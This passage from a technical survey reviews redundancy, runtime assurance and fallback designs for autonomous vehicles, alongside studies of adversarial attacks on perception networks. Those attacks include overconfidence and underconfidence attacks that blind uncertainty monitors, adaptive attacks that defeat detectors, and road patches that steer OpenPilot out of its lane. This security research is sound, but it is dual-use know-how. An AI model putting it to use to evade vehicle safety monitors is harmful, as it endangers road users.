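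Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure the attacker's effort instead, as the counterpart of the time until a random failure. They study a motor controller with three encrypted channels and a majority vote. To control the vote, an attacker has to find two keys if the channels use different keys, but only one if they share a key. Two cameras running the same network resemble channels with a shared key. Gashi and colleagues also mention an indirect attack that disables one channel and relies on another to fail by accident. An overconfidence attack on a frame that fog has already spoiled is similar, because the attack disables the monitor and the fog causes the accidental failure.

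### What the channels share

Redundant designs can be ranked by how much their channels have in common, from most to least.

| Design | What the channels share | What one manipulated object must do to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks on one camera | The image, and often the training data | Mislead all the networks through one image |
| Several cameras | The visible scene and the type of sensor | Look wrong from several positions |
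| Different sensor types | The physical scene and the software that combines the readings | Mislead each sensor by different physical means |
| A separate simple system with its own sensor | The physical scene, the brakes and perhaps the power supply | Also defeat a simple rule, such as "brake if something solid is close" |

Extra networks on one camera cost little, but an update can undo their diversity. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. In a car, the new errors might include cases where the camera network had been compensating for a weakness in another sensor. Retraining would then cause both to fail together, even though every average improved. Bloomfield and colleagues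 did not test for this, but found no reason to rule it out.

Using several cameras protects against a dirty lens or an attacker with access to one camera's data connection. It protects much less against a changed object that all the cameras can see.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for using different sensor types and proposes three separately engineered subsystems that decide by majority vote. If each makes a dangerous mistake with probability at most $p$, the majority does so with probability at most $3cp^2$, where $c$ accounts for correlation. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $c = 1$, the bound is 3 in 100 million. If each pair shares 5 percent of its failures, $c$ is about 500 and the bound rises to 15 in a million. The paper states that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. This may be nearly true of accidental errors, but physical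 tests are needed to show whether one object can mislead both sensors.

A simple system with its own sensor, such as emergency braking with a dedicated radar, shares the least with the main system. Many designs only approach this level of separation. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fallback that groups the points from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and recognises objects by fixed rules about size and shape. The fallback contains no neural network, but one of the networks it would replace also uses lidar data. The paper's road tests did not include the switch to this fallback.

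### What consistency checks assume

A check between sensors relies on a manipulation not misleading both in the same way. Aslam and colleagues put a box with a picture of a car on it in front of a test vehicle. The camera network labelled it a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone the car needed for braking, the monitor detected the conflict and the car made an emergency stop. The test shows that the monitor works on an obvious conflict, but the picture was not designed to fool both sensors.

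Checks over time assume that real objects move smoothly and that errors are brief. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that compares the objects the main system reports with lidar data and tests whether their motion is plausible. The monitor reliably detected errors large enough to be dangerous. A simpler rule is to react only after several consecutive frames agree. Bloomfield and colleagues propose this for an automated golf cart that came to a full stop after a single mistaken brake signal. Waiting for five frames at twenty frames a second takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 9 metres. The rule filters out flickering errors but not a manipulated sign.

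Perception tasks can also check each other. On the golf cart, one function recognises objects and another measures distance. If the first finds a vehicle, the second should return a plausible distance, and if there is no object, the second should return nothing. The check relies on the two tasks failing separately, which is doubtful if both use the same image.

Checks against maps depend on a current map and an accurate estimate of the vehicle's position, and checks against physics depend on the designer having correctly judged what is possible. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the aircraft stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays.

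### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids estimating the correlation by pairing a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, with a channel B that is simple enough to contain no dangerous faults. The idea came from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and must fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

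Both channels must fail for the system to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, namely that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Since imperfection is a fixed property of B, the same on every demand, it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

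$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the chance that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ is the chance that B is imperfect. This step is invalid when both channels are fallible, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard and that B is likely to fail too.

In practice the channels may still share a misunderstood requirement or a common part, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for common causes:

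$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

They suggest one in 100,000 for $C$, one in 1,000 for $P_A$ and one in 100 for $P_B$, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$. Lowering both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but $C$ would keep the total above one in 100,000.

The argument also partly holds against attackers. If an attacker can make A fail at will, $p_A$ is 1 and the bound without common causes is $p_B$, or one in 100. B is therefore 99 percent likely to stop every such attack, and 1 percent likely to have a fault that an attacker might exploit every time.

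However, B needs correct inputs. When B is a monitor of A, Littlewood and Rushby replace $C$ with a term for failures of shared mechanisms, such as a common sensor. They expect careful engineering to make this term small, which is reasonable for random sensor faults. But if the monitor judges confidence from the same camera image that the network uses, failures caused by a manipulated image count toward the shared term, and improving the monitor does not reduce it. It is also hard to claim that a monitor is perfect if it is itself a neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires more assurance for the guards than for the machine-learning sensor they check, and recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards.

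Even a perfect monitor protects only the property it checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A monitor that checked for collision risks detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission in 44 percent of the runs, the same as without a monitor.

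### Switching to a verified fallback

Aviation applies a similar idea to the controls through run-time assurance, in which a small verified component between a complex controller and the vehicle overrides unsafe commands. In its simplest form, the simplex architecture, a monitor detects an approaching safety limit and a switch then hands control to a verified backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers can replace a neural network without repeating the proof.

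The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe states as those from which the backup can keep the vehicle out of danger.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works this way. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain heights. If the path would hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness and was diving towards the Arizona desert.

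But the proof assumes that the monitor has the vehicle's correct position. A car at 130 km/h whose backup brakes at 4 m/s² needs 163 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the backup when an obstacle is that far away. If a manipulated input makes the obstacle seem 50 metres farther away than it is, the switch happens 50 metres too late and the car hits the obstacle at 72 km/h, even though every component has worked as verified.

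Designers therefore check the monitor's inputs too. Hobbs and colleagues describe tests for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. The F-16 system must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because faulty navigation data might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These tests work better against broken sensors than against attackers, who can keep false values within the normal range.

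*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) plans so that the fallback remains possible for any perception error within a chosen bound. A wide bound makes the vehicle cautious all the time, while a narrow one triggers the fallback more often. The vehicle must still notice when the error exceeds the bound, and an overconfidence attack can prevent it from doing so.

### The cost of more sensors

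A disagreement between two channels shows that something is wrong, but not which channel is wrong. A third channel can resolve the disagreement by majority vote, or the designer can decide in advance which of the two to trust. The golf cart used its lidar as the primary sensor and its stereo camera as a check, so an attacker who wanted to control the distance reading would know that the lidar mattered more.

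Most disagreements are harmless. Sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing every object would cause constant needless alerts. Aslam and colleagues therefore compare only objects in the car's braking zone. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes the same problem in a design with two different perception systems, where many insignificant differences can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Relaxing the comparison also carries a risk, because fewer false alarms typically mean more missed objects (*Safe Perception*, 2022).

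Each added alarm also brings more false alarms. At twenty frames a second, a false alarm rate of one frame in 10,000 produces about seven false alarms an hour. Five such alarms, any of which can stop the car, could cause 36 needless stops an hour. Requiring two alarms to agree would prevent most of these, but the car would miss a hazard that only one sensor detects. An attacker who only wants to stop the car benefits from every added alarm, because triggering the weakest one is enough.

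People may also switch off a system that interferes too often. During the development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and designed it to act only after an alert pilot would have acted.

Suppressing alarms can remove the independence that justified the second channel. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft ignored its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. One of the computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, but it still counted as healthy, so the warning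 never reached the crew.

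## Tests of confidence estimates on recorded images

A detector without a guarantee might still catch most attacks in practice, and early results were encouraging. The dropout-based detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 caught 96 percent of manipulated handwritten digits and rejected fewer than 1 percent of normal ones.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried stronger attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The detector caught 75 percent of the manipulated digits and 95 percent of the manipulated photographs from CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. They then assumed an adaptive attacker who knew everything about the network and the detector. The detector still caught 60 percent of the images in their first attempt, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there, but their second attempt succeeded 98 percent of the time.

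The attacker did have to make larger changes than against an undefended network. On digits the changes were about 80 percent larger, and people could almost see them. On CIFAR-10 they were five times larger but still invisible. Dropout forces larger changes because the attacker can't know which parts of the network will be switched off, so the manipulated image has to work on many versions of the network at once.

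### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and called the dropout detector the only one "not completely broken". Six were much weaker than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no protection and three added very little.

The least effective detectors used a second neural network to recognise manipulated images. One caught 98.5 percent of manipulated images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who adapted to it evaded it every time with changes only 10 percent larger. On CIFAR-10, it could catch 70 percent of manipulated images only by also rejecting 40 percent of normal ones.

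Another detector compared each image's internal features with those of the training images and rejected unusual images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80 percent of the manipulated images as more typical than the originals, although the attacker had not tried to fool it. A monitor that measures distance from the training data could therefore rate a manipulated frame as more typical than the original.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven detectors because the developers had not released their code, and the rebuilt versions may differ in detail from the originals. The images were also small, at most 32 pixels on a side. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing against an attacker who knows the detector, using more than one dataset, and reporting false alarms along with detections, but this advice applies to larger images too.

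### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

These detectors were meant to catch images that cause a new wrong answer. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked only the confidence scores, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack raised confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in correct ones, without changing any prediction.

The study measured the damage by ranking predictions by confidence, accepting only the top share and computing the error rate among those accepted. It then averaged this error rate over all possible shares. For ResNet-50, a widely used network with an accuracy of 76 percent, the average was 7 percent without an attack and 46 percent under an attacker who could see the network's labels but not its internals. Across five networks, the same attacker raised the average by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5.

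When the attacker had full access to another network, EfficientNet, almost all of the most confident 20 percent of its predictions were wrong. EfficientNet gets about 22 percent of the images wrong in total, so the attack gave nearly every mistake higher confidence than nearly every correct answer, which is close to the worst possible ranking. A fallback rule that trusted only the most confident fifth of predictions would have accepted almost nothing but errors, and checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

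More elaborate confidence scores also failed. For an ensemble of five networks, the average error rate rose from 6 percent to between 29 and 38 percent, depending on how closely the attacker's own networks resembled the target. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better. Dropout did somewhat better than the ordinary score on the same network, but using 30 passes instead of 10 made no difference. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked a network that had learned which images to reject. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the images it accepted rose from 0.7 to 8.3 percent.

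This attacker needs to know the right answer for each image to decide whether to raise or lower confidence. This requirement makes it harder to attack thousands of images, although another accurate model could supply the answers. It hardly hinders someone who targets one road sign and can see what it shows.

Ledda and colleagues removed the requirement by lowering uncertainty on every image, whether the network's answer was right or wrong. They assumed full access to the network and used CIFAR-10. Ensembles of five networks were the least robust method and dropout was the most robust. This does not contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who found ensembles more robust than a single network, not more robust than dropout.

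They then mixed 600 familiar images with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, and manipulated the unfamiliar images. As the changes grew, the networks began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. A monitor that behaved this way would trigger fallbacks mainly on the kinds of frames the network was trained to handle.

The same paper covers semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects and where the network has missed an object, which is where a warning is most useful to a planner. A general attack lowered overall uncertainty but was less effective along edges. An attack designed for segmentation lowered uncertainty at every pixel, though the paper illustrates this with only two images.

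### Unfamiliar images

A fallback is often most needed when the scene is unlike anything in the training data. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) tested networks on photographs of house numbers after training them only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs. Any answer would be wrong, so an ideal system would have rejected every image. The networks rejected an image if their confidence was below 0.9, and the attacker had full access to the networks.

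| Source of the confidence score | Rejected without an attack | Pixel values changed by up to 1.6% of their range | Changed by up to 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 53% | about 40% | 76% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| Distance to class centres (DUQ) | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| Gaussian process (DUE) | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| Gaussian process (SNGP) | 90% | 2% | 0% |

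A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The two networks that use one gave very different results. A good result on one dataset is also weak evidence about another. DUE, one of the two, looks robust in the table, but in a test where it was trained on handwritten digits and shown letters, its rejection rate fell from 69 to 1 percent.

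The ensembles were tested with a weaker version of the attack, to match the one used in adversarial training, so their results may be too favourable. The ordinary ensemble rejected more images when the changes were larger, probably because the attack overshot rather than because the ensemble was robust. Adversarial training helped, but at the largest changes the adversarially trained ensemble still accepted 30 percent of the images it should have rejected.

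Other researchers had already built out-of-distribution detectors meant to withstand manipulation. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) re-tested them and found that the original tests had been too easy. Some had allowed only very small changes to the images, and others had attacked the classifier rather than the detector. One published defence had an AUC of 81 percent when the attack targeted the classifier, but 54 percent, little better than chance, when it targeted the detector. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) also distinguish between these two targets in *Out-of-Distribution Data*.

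The new tests used CIFAR-10 as familiar data and eight other datasets as unfamiliar data. The attacker had full access and could change each pixel value by up to 3 percent of its range. The table gives the AUC for four of the detectors.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a distance score | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
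| OpenGAN, trained with artificial unfamiliar examples | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE, trained with manipulated unfamiliar images | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| New detector by Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

An attacker can cause needless fallbacks by manipulating familiar images, or prevent needed ones by manipulating unfamiliar images. In the harsher test, where the attacker manipulated both, every earlier detector did worse than chance. When the attacker manipulated only the unfamiliar images, the best earlier detector reached 65 percent, which is better than chance but far too low for a safety function.

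The new detector uses features from an adversarially trained network and learns from manipulated familiar images, manipulated unfamiliar images and artificial examples from a generator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with ten times as many steps as they used on the other detectors, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUC fell to 55 percent when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked. The detector's developers also ran the test themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows how much such a result can depend on the attacker's persistence.

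### Adversarial training and the range of uncertainty

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training, which is meant to protect the predicted label, also protects the uncertainty estimate to some extent. They measured the uncertainty span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest uncertainty an attacker can produce on an image. A span of zero means the attacker cannot change the uncertainty estimate.

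Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the output:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get the same.

The theoretical argument uses two classes, A and B. Suppose a share $z$ of images that look a certain way show A. Ordinary training drives the network's probability for A, called $\alpha$, towards $z$. In adversarial training, an attacker first moves the output by up to $\beta$ towards the wrong class, so the network minimises

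$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Training lowers the network's confidence because the penalty is very high when an attacker makes a confident answer wrong.

Adversarial training narrows the range of entropy an attacker can produce from both ends. With two classes, entropy is highest where both have a probability of one half, which is also where the predicted label changes. If an attacker can rarely change the label, high entropy is also hard to reach. At the low end, the network starts with more uncertainty, so the attacker has to remove more of it to reach a given low value. The effect at the low end matters more for a missed fallback, but it is the weaker of the two, because an attacker who can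 change the output by a large amount can still reach low entropy. The theory also covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between the network and the attacker.

The experiments gave an attacker full access to 23 publicly available models with adversarial training and used 8,000 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, where the highest possible entropy is 2.30, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models. The remaining model had a span of 0.15, but the team considers that result unreliable because this type of attack is known to work poorly on that model's design. On ImageNet, where the highest possible entropy is 6.91, the spans were between 1.35 and 2.27.

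In the journal version, the team also compared an ordinary segmentation network with an adversarially trained one. The attacker could reduce the ordinary network's uncertainty to zero or raise it almost to the maximum of 3.04. The average span was 2.64 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The comparison covered only one network of each kind, and their different architectures may explain part of the gap.

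After an overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were overconfident on average. In the worst case, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points. Most of the other models had been so underconfident before the attack that it brought their confidence scores closer to their accuracy.

One underconfident CIFAR-10 model was right on 86 percent of normal images, but its average confidence was 39 points lower, at about 47 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, it would probably trigger a fallback on most images. Rescaling the scores would correct the underconfidence but would also widen the span available to the attacker. This model had one of the narrowest spans even though its labels were among the easiest to change, so a narrow span may partly reflect scores that are all close together.

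This could also explain why Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. They measured whether correct answers still ranked above wrong ones in confidence. If the scores are close together, a small change can reverse their order. A fallback threshold depends on that order, so the span alone is not enough to judge a monitor.

The team also tested six of the CIFAR-10 models on unfamiliar images, using classes from CIFAR-100. For five of them, an attack lowered the AUC from 82–84 percent to 64–68 percent. The sixth, which had the highest AUC without an attack, fell from 84 to 35 percent. All of these tests used entropy, so they don't show whether adversarial training also protects scores based on disagreement between networks. The team used the same attack on every model, and a stronger one might produce wider spans.

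### Agreement between perception tasks

Instead of protecting a single score, a monitor can compare the outputs of two perception tasks. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired networks that draw boxes around objects with networks that outline each object pixel by pixel. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score combines the share of boxes with a match and the share of outlines with a match:

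$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}$$

If one network finds ten objects and the other finds eight, and six of them match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The monitor flags the image if the score falls below a threshold.

The tests covered 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 road images from the BDD100K driving dataset. The attacker had full access to one network in each pair and tried to add, remove or mislabel objects. Every pair distinguished manipulated images from normal ones with an AUC above 85 percent. Most exceeded 95 percent, and the best reached 99.9 percent. The check also detected a physical patch that interfered with traffic-sign detection. It needs no extra training.

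Pairs of similar networks worked better than pairs of very different ones. Similar networks agreed more on normal images, and when an attack spread from one to the other, it produced different errors in each, so their consistency score fell as low as zero. In one such case, an attack on a box-drawing network lowered its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.2, and that of an outlining network with a similar structure from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of an outlining network with a different structure fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

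The pair of networks that best detects an attack may provide poor redundancy. Two similar networks can reveal an attack by failing in different ways, but then neither network's output is usable for driving. The car would need another sensor or a fallback that requires very little perception.

These results apply to an attacker who targets one network. An attacker who makes both networks report the same false object would be a harder test. An overconfidence attack that only raises the score of an existing mistake may also escape the check, because the boxes and outlines could stay the same.

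### From images to vehicles

Most of these experiments concern image classification, but a car or aircraft also has to locate what it recognises. Dario and colleagues, who compared monitors for runway detection, note that very few out-of-distribution detectors exist for locating objects. They also argue that recognising unfamiliar images predicts errors only roughly at best, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. A high AUC for recognising unfamiliar images therefore does not show how many dangerous outputs a monitor would let through. Their own measures, residual hazard and availability cost, assess this more directly.

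Tests on recorded images score each image separately and do not measure what the vehicle does next. They can therefore overstate the danger of a single confident error, which a planner may ignore, and understate the danger of small errors that accumulate. Ten small errors in the same direction may move a car out of its lane, although none of them looks serious alone.

Recorded images also show only the view from the path that the recording vehicle took. If an attack makes a car drift, its camera soon captures the road from a different angle. The manipulation might then stop working, confidence might fall, and the fallback might start in time, or the new view might cause further errors. A test on recorded images can't show which would happen, because the recording contains no frames from the new angle.

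Image tests count a rejected frame as a success, but on the road the fallback must also work. OpenPilot's fallback failed because the manipulated road patch had also distorted the predicted path.

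## Simulated runs with the safety mechanisms switched on

On the manipulated road patch in the study by Jiao and colleagues, low confidence in the lane lines made OpenPilot rely more on a predicted path that was also wrong. In a simplified case, the lines are still right but the path runs 1.2 metres too far to the left. With a confidence of 0.9 in the lines, the planner aims 0.12 metres too far to the left. With a confidence of 0.2, it aims 0.96 metres too far, so its response to a justified drop in confidence makes the error eight times as large.

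A wrong output can also be harmless, because a car leaves its lane only if the errors continue over many frames. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), who introduced this road patch in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated the effect of one manipulated frame on a car whose steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if the frame made OpenPilot command a 90-degree turn, the angle would change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame, and at 72 km/h the car would move about 0.3 millimetres sideways.

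### A planner that takes uncertainty into account

When overall confidence falls below its threshold, Jiao and colleagues' version of OpenPilot uses the highest-confidence output from the last seven frames, about a third of a second. It estimates the uncertainty of each lane point from 20 dropout passes, while still running at about 20 frames a second, and moves both lane lines inwards by that amount. The steering controller tries to keep the car between the new lines, and the car brakes.

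The original OpenPilot drifted more than 1.5 metres at 72 km/h when tested on recorded motorway images, with a simple motion model that shifted the camera view as the car moved. The new version drifted about 67 percent less. In a full driving simulator, the original drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the new version 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55 to 90 percent. A typical car on an American motorway leaves its lane after drifting about 0.74 metres, so the new version stayed in its lane in every simulator setting.

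The attacker in these tests ignored the confidence score, so the 55 to 90 percent benefit applies only once confidence has dropped. If an attack kept confidence above the threshold, the car would use the ordinary planner and the benefit would be zero.

An attacker who adapts to the design could exploit two of its details. The system chooses the frame with the highest confidence score out of seven, which works if wrong frames have low scores, but an attack that raised the score of one wrong frame could get that frame chosen. And because the car brakes whenever confidence is low, an underconfidence attack could slow it down on an empty road. Jiao and colleagues did not test either attack, and they give no figure for how often worn markings or glare would trigger the braking.

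### A real car with its standard safety features

Sato and colleagues had already tested the road patch against the unmodified OpenPilot. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the patch made the car leave its lane at least 97.5 percent of the time. This took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds they assume a driver needs to react. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions.

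The simulator did not include features such as lane departure warning or automatic emergency braking, so Sato and colleagues also tested a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot installed. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a dead-end road and drove at 45 km/h. They fed errors recorded in the simulator into the output of the lane detection model instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with these errors and in none of the ten runs without them.

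The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection model as the steering, which made this a common-cause failure. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. The emergency brakes never came on. According to the car's manual, they act only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids needless braking but leaves little time to stop. Cardboard may also be harder for the car's sensors to detect than a concrete barrier, so the test could make the braking system look worse than it is.

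### Emergency braking and an attentive driver

The Camry test used one combination of features, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributes. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanisms separately and together in a simulator running a newer version of OpenPilot.

The simulated car travelled at 80 km/h and approached a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres behind. In the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed, sped up, slowed down or stopped suddenly, another vehicle cut in, or one of two vehicles ahead changed lanes. In each scenario, the team injected a false distance to the vehicle ahead, a false road curvature or both. Ten repeats of every combination gave 360 runs for each set of safety mechanisms, with 120 for each type of error.

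The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Emergency braking** divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed and brakes if the resulting time to collision is too short. It used either the same false data as OpenPilot or an independent sensor.
- **The command check** copies a safety check in OpenPilot's hardware. It blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s².
- **The simulated driver** watches the road all the time and reacts 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible hazard. The driver brakes hard for a hazard ahead and steers back to the middle when the car gets too close to a lane line.

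When these mechanisms gave conflicting commands, emergency braking had the highest priority and the command check the lowest. With all the mechanisms off, every run with an injected error ended in a crash or a lane departure. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without injected errors, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination of mechanisms prevented.

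| Mechanisms switched on | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Braking on false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, check and braking on false data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check and braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

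In the runs with false distances, emergency braking prevented all 120 accidents when it had its own independent sensor, but only 23 when it used OpenPilot's data. Suppose a car at 65 km/h is 10 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, so they will collide in two seconds. At this speed, the simulated system brakes if the time to collision is below about 4.8 seconds. But if the camera system reports a distance of 40 metres, the calculated time is eight seconds and the brakes stay off.

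An independent distance sensor helped much less against false curvature, because it measures the gap ahead, not the car's position in the lane. Emergency braking still prevented about 40 percent of these accidents. In those runs, the car approached the vehicle ahead quickly enough to trigger the brakes and stopped before leaving the lane.

With both errors at once, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, but the driver, command check and independent braking together prevented only 51.7 percent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking taking priority over the driver, since most of these accidents were lane departures, which call for steering. That is probably part of the reason, but the command check also seems to have interfered with the driver. Adding only the command check to the driver, without emergency braking, lowered prevention to 38.3 percent,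 and adding braking to that pair raised it to 51.7 percent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the command check had this effect.

A difference of 31 percentage points over 120 runs is too large to be due to chance if the runs are independent. But the runs are ten repeats of only 12 situations, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

The driver's reaction time mattered most for steering. With false curvature, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5 percent of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent. On a road with a quarter of the normal grip, similar to ice, the driver, command check and braking based on false data together prevented only 18.3 percent of accidents, down from 47.3 percent with normal grip. The simulated driver never looks away, so these results are weak evidence about real drivers, who may not notice a hazard without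 a warning.

The study also tested a fallback controller, a neural network that learned to drive from error-free runs and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. It prevented only 23 to 40 percent of accidents, even though it received correct sensor data throughout. In runs with false distances, it avoided almost all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but the car left its lane in 66 percent of runs. Detecting the fault was not enough to prevent most accidents, because the network itself drove badly.

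None of these mechanisms used OpenPilot's confidence score, and the study did not test a handover triggered by low confidence. The team injected the errors at the model's output, so no manipulated image reached the network to lower the score. The runs resemble a successful overconfidence attack in that respect. They indicate what other mechanisms can do when the confidence score gives no warning, but not how often that would happen.

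### Cleaning up the image first

Another approach is to reduce the error before it reaches the planner. Some of the same researchers tested this on OpenPilot's model in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They manipulated the part of each recorded frame that showed the vehicle ahead and measured the average error in its estimated distance. The table gives the results for the strongest attack. Positive numbers mean the vehicle appeared farther away than it was.

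| Defence | Error within 20 metres | Error at 60 to 80 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m |
| Blurring | +25.6 m | +2.2 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m |
| Image restoration with a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m |

A diffusion model is a network that generates images, and here it was used to rebuild the frame without the manipulation. Three of the defences reduced the error at close range to 5 or 6 metres. With an error of 5 metres, the calculated time to collision in the example above would be three seconds, and the emergency brakes would still come on.

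Random changes to the image made distant vehicles appear 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. With the adversarially trained model, ordinary random noise also made vehicles 60 to 80 metres away appear 43 metres too close. The diffusion model needed one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 36 to 72 metres. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that no single defence protects against every attack.

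Sato and colleagues found a similar result for lane detection. They tested five image-filtering methods, and whenever a filter was mild enough for the car to drive normally in all scenarios, the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

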